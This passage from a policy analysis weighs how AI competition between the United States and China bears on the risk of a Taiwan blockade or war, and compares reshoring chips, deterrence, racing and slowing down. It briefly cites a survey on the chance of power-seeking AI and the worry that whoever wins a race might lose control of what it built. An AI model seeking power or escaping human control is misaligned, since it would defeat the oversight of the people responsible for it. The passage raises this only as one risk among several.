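Goldstein expects the opposite effect. He accepts that chip plants in America should in theory make the country safer by reducing its dependence on foreign suppliers in a crisis. But he fears that TSMC's investment of about $250 billion in ten Arizona plants will instead give Americans a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan. The two effects may come at different times, because business ties form as soon as a company starts spending, whereas dependence falls only when the factories and packaging plants are working. The American stake in Taiwan could therefore rise for several years before it fell.

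The effect on deterrence also depends on where production moves. In January 2026 the United States formalised the Pax Silica Declaration, an agreement on technology supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have signed. Taiwan supports it but is not on the Stimson Center's list of signatories. Pham and Scholten argue that TSMC's suppliers do more to deter war than TSMC itself. If they are right, a factory in Arizona that still bought Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals would leave much of that deterrent in place, at least if China wanted to use Taiwan's factories.

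The strongest reason for building American chip factories is that they would reduce the damage if a blockade happened, whatever Beijing's motive. This benefit has little to do with deterrence, so it does not depend on guessing how presidents or Chinese leaders would respond to the factories.

### Whether AI makes Taiwan worth a war

Hsiao thinks American policymakers will find it increasingly hard to separate competition over AI from the dispute over Taiwan. She wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan to make a business case for the island's stability, both to Americans and to Beijing. Someone could accept this case for preserving peace without promising to fight.

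An opinion article on the website of Cerberus, an American investment firm, goes further, calling Taiwan's autonomy "a prerequisite for U.S. AI dominance" and warning Trump not to treat the island as a bargaining chip. The article points out that AI depends on packaging plants, memory, testing facilities and server factories as well as the foundry, and that much of this is in Taiwan. That is a good reason not to trade the island away for a better tariff deal. It is less useful for deciding what the United States should do if deterrence fails, because a war could destroy the factories American forces were trying to save.

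Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a similar account of Taiwan's value to the House Oversight Committee in September 2025. According to Defense One, he thought trends supported a prediction of human-level AI by 2029, and said that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression". He recommended stricter limits on chip sales to China and a second CHIPS Act, to follow the 2022 law that offered about $52 billion in incentives for American chipmaking. But these measures would help the United States just as much whether or not it intended to fight a war over Taiwan.

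Hammond also worried that the United States might build AGI but China would get most of the economic growth by using it in factories. If Chinese leaders expected that, they would have less reason to fear an American breakthrough, and so less reason to blockade Taiwan to prevent one.

McCallion thinks a war would be far worse than losing the chips, so he wants Washington to ease tensions with Beijing, reaffirm its One China policy and use the time to buy more chips elsewhere. He favors new chip factories partly because they would weaken the American stake in Taiwan, which would let the United States stay out of a war. People who want to defend the island see that weaker stake as a drawback.

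McCallion published his paper on 5 October 2022, two days before the first broad export controls and eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He noted that advanced logic chips made up only 2% of the chip market. AI has since made them far more valuable, so he probably underestimated what Americans would lose. He also argued that China was much further behind in chipmaking than American officials feared, because its companies made only 5.9% of the chips used in China in 2020, against a government target of 40%. Those 2020 figures are little evidence of China's chipmaking ability in 2026.

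His comparison of costs has held up better than his figures. By Bloomberg Economics' estimates, a war would cost the United States about twice as much as a year-long blockade. If sending American forces would either break the blockade quickly, at almost no cost, or start a war, then counting only lost income, intervening would be worthwhile only if the chance of war was below about half. Two of the five open-ended CSIS war games ended in general war, but five games are far too few to estimate its probability.

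The calculation leaves out the lives lost in a war and the risk that it would become nuclear, both of which strengthen McCallion's case. It also leaves out any lasting loss of American leadership in AI, which Hsiao and the Cerberus author might reasonably consider much larger than the income lost in a blockade. To justify war, however, that loss would have to be very large and fighting would have to prevent it, which it might not do because the fabs would be in the middle of the battlefield.

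Supporters of a firm commitment could answer that if the threat of war deters China, Americans get the benefit without having to fight. Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* applies this reasoning to Taiwan's own policy. It argues that coercing Taiwan would become riskier for China if the world relied on the island for AI infrastructure, innovation and governance as well as chips, because allies would have more reason to defend it. That reliance should discourage China if it wants to avoid a world crisis, but it would make Taiwan a better target if China wanted to slow American AI.

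Goldstein objects that Americans would care less about Taiwan than the Chinese would. The United States would be risking war with a highly motivated nuclear power, close to that power's coast, over what he considers secondary interests. Chinese leaders who agreed with him would discount an American threat based on chips. He also complains that officials in Taipei are telling the American foreign policy elite that Taiwan is indispensable. Chips may also be a poor basis for a commitment because their importance changes with technology and with where companies build. A promise based on the balance of power in Asia, or on Taiwan's democracy, would still hold after a chip packaging plant opened in Arizona.

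The American Conservative's *Taiwan Isn’t the Flashpoint for War that Analysts Say It Is* argues that there is not much of a problem to solve. It notes that China has not tried to take the island by force in almost 50 years of the present arrangement, that it waited for Britain and Portugal to hand back Hong Kong and Macau, and that the two sides said very little about Taiwan at the Trump–Xi summit in Washington. But Beijing could be patient over Hong Kong because it expected to get the city back, and from 1984 it had a treaty that set the date. It has no such assurance about Taiwan. China's past patience is also poor evidence of how it would act if waiting suddenly became dangerous, as it would if Chinese leaders came to expect a decisive American lead in AI.

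### The case for extending the lead

In June 2026 Bessent said that America's biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). If he is right, slowing down is dangerous, and the United States should build as much as it can while Taiwan's factories are still delivering chips.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard partly for the sake of safety. He thought a comfortable lead would give American developers time to make their systems controllable, and that the US government could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. A company three months ahead could do at most three months of extra safety work before its rival caught up, so the plan needs a bigger lead than most observers think the United States has.

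Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. They think Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war, and could then intimidate China into accepting American rules or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumed that Washington would want strict safety rules once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration wants such rules, and add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home.

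The first of these assumptions matters most for Taiwan, because a lead large enough for the United States to dictate terms might give Beijing a reason to act. A rapid breakthrough would first require years of building data centres. Satellites can see that construction, and Chinese leaders could act while the chips for the data centres were still in Taiwan. Supporters of racing could argue that a fast enough breakthrough would leave a blockade no time to work, but that is true only of a blockade begun in the last few months before the breakthrough.

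### The case that racing raises the risk of war

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence: China might win, the race might start a war, or the winner might lose control of what it built. They worry most about the last. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043.

Their only claim about Taiwan is that a race would make a crisis in the strait more likely to turn into war. Military AI would leave commanders less time to decide. A government falling behind might let machines make some decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces.

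These dangers could matter a great deal in a quarantine. Suppose Chinese coast guard ships were holding up a cargo of AI chips while American escorts waited nearby, and each government was using AI to interpret the other's movements. If both also believed that the next year would decide which country led the world, a small incident would be harder to ignore. The argument is plausible, but the situation it describes has never occurred, and Rendall and colleagues support it mainly by citing other writers who agree.

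They also doubt that the race has properly begun. Neither country is yet as secretive as the rivals in the nuclear arms race were, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies talk of an AI race, who concludes that "US-associated actors" produced almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if Washington believes that story. But China could start racing because Americans keep saying there is a race.

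American boasts about winning could persuade Chinese leaders who still think superintelligence is science fiction to take it seriously. Public American warnings that AI might soon escape human control could do the same, because they also reveal how powerful its developers expect it to become.

Rendall and colleagues recommend research on AI safety, which the United States could do alone and share. During the Cold War, it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues also want more Chinese experts in international meetings on AI safety. These steps would require little sacrifice, and China would not have to trust an American promise. But they would do little to relieve a Chinese fear of American dominance, since safer American AI would serve American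 power just as well.

They are less hopeful about a worldwide halt to frontier AI, partly because better algorithms should eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If that happens, Taiwan's factories and a blockade will both matter less to the outcome.

### What slowing down would do to the value of a blockade

Slowing American AI would give Beijing less reason to panic, because a gradual shift in power gives governments longer to reach a settlement. But it would also give a blockade longer to work. If a breakthrough were due six months after chip shipments stopped, the United States would still have 63% of its normal compute by then, compared with 16% if it were due after two years.

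The effect of slowing down depends partly on how Americans do it. Testing models for longer while buying chips at the same rate would leave them just as dependent on Taiwan. If they bought fewer chips, their stock would grow more slowly and a blockade would take away a smaller share of it. Slowing down would also give the first American packaging plants time to open, in 2028 and 2029. Reshoring therefore fits better with slowing down than with racing.

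### Amodei's essay and Trump's replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

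American companies can let in evaluators and coordinate with each other before China agrees to anything. This makes sense only if the United States is far enough ahead to lose some time, or if losing control of AI is a worse danger than losing ground to China. Supporting global cooperation also requires believing that Beijing would accept limits and that others could check its compliance. In 2025 Amodei had hoped that export controls might give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. The two positions are compatible if controls hold China back while American companies take more care, but Chinese leaders might see that combination as an attempt to make the American lead permanent.

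Trump answered within two days. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and that the United States was leading China "and will continue to do so". He thought the country needed only a smart president to keep AI under control. In these replies, he assumed that the contest has a winner, that China is competing for the same prize and would use any American pause to get ahead, and that China will let itself be beaten. But if winning meant what Trump says it does, Beijing would have a strong reason to interfere, and he did not explain why it would not.

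Both men assume that the United States is ahead, but the evidence is mixed on whether it could pause without losing its lead. Chinese models were only months behind in 2026, so a pause of half a year could erase the visible lead. But the United States had about seven times as much compute, which China could not match in that time. Chinese companies would also have less to copy if American companies released fewer models.

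Trump's policy has been more open to compromise than his slogans. After meeting Xi in November, he spoke in favour of "minimum guardrails" for AI. By the start of December neither government had offered to slow down, and Washington was still pressing TSMC to build faster in Arizona.

### The premise behind each policy

| Position | Premise it relies on | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
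| Move chip production to the United States | American factories and packaging plants can replace much of the supply before a blockade happens | The packaging plants slip well past 2029, or demand grows faster than American output |
| Keep the factories in Taiwan so that Americans will defend it | American willingness to fight depends heavily on chips | Arms sales and military plans for Taiwan hold steady as Arizona's output grows |
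| Commit to defending Taiwan because AI depends on it | A threat to fight would deter Beijing, or fighting would keep the chips coming | Chinese planners expect American intervention and prepare a blockade anyway |
| Refuse to go to war over chips | A war would cost Americans more than losing the chips | Escorts could reopen the route with little risk of a wider war |
| Extend the American lead quickly | The United States can get far ahead before China reacts | China links Taiwan to American AI in its threats or military planning, or its models stay close behind |
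| Slow down and cooperate with China | China is not racing, and would answer restraint with restraint | A secret Chinese state project comes to light, or Beijing speeds up while American companies wait |
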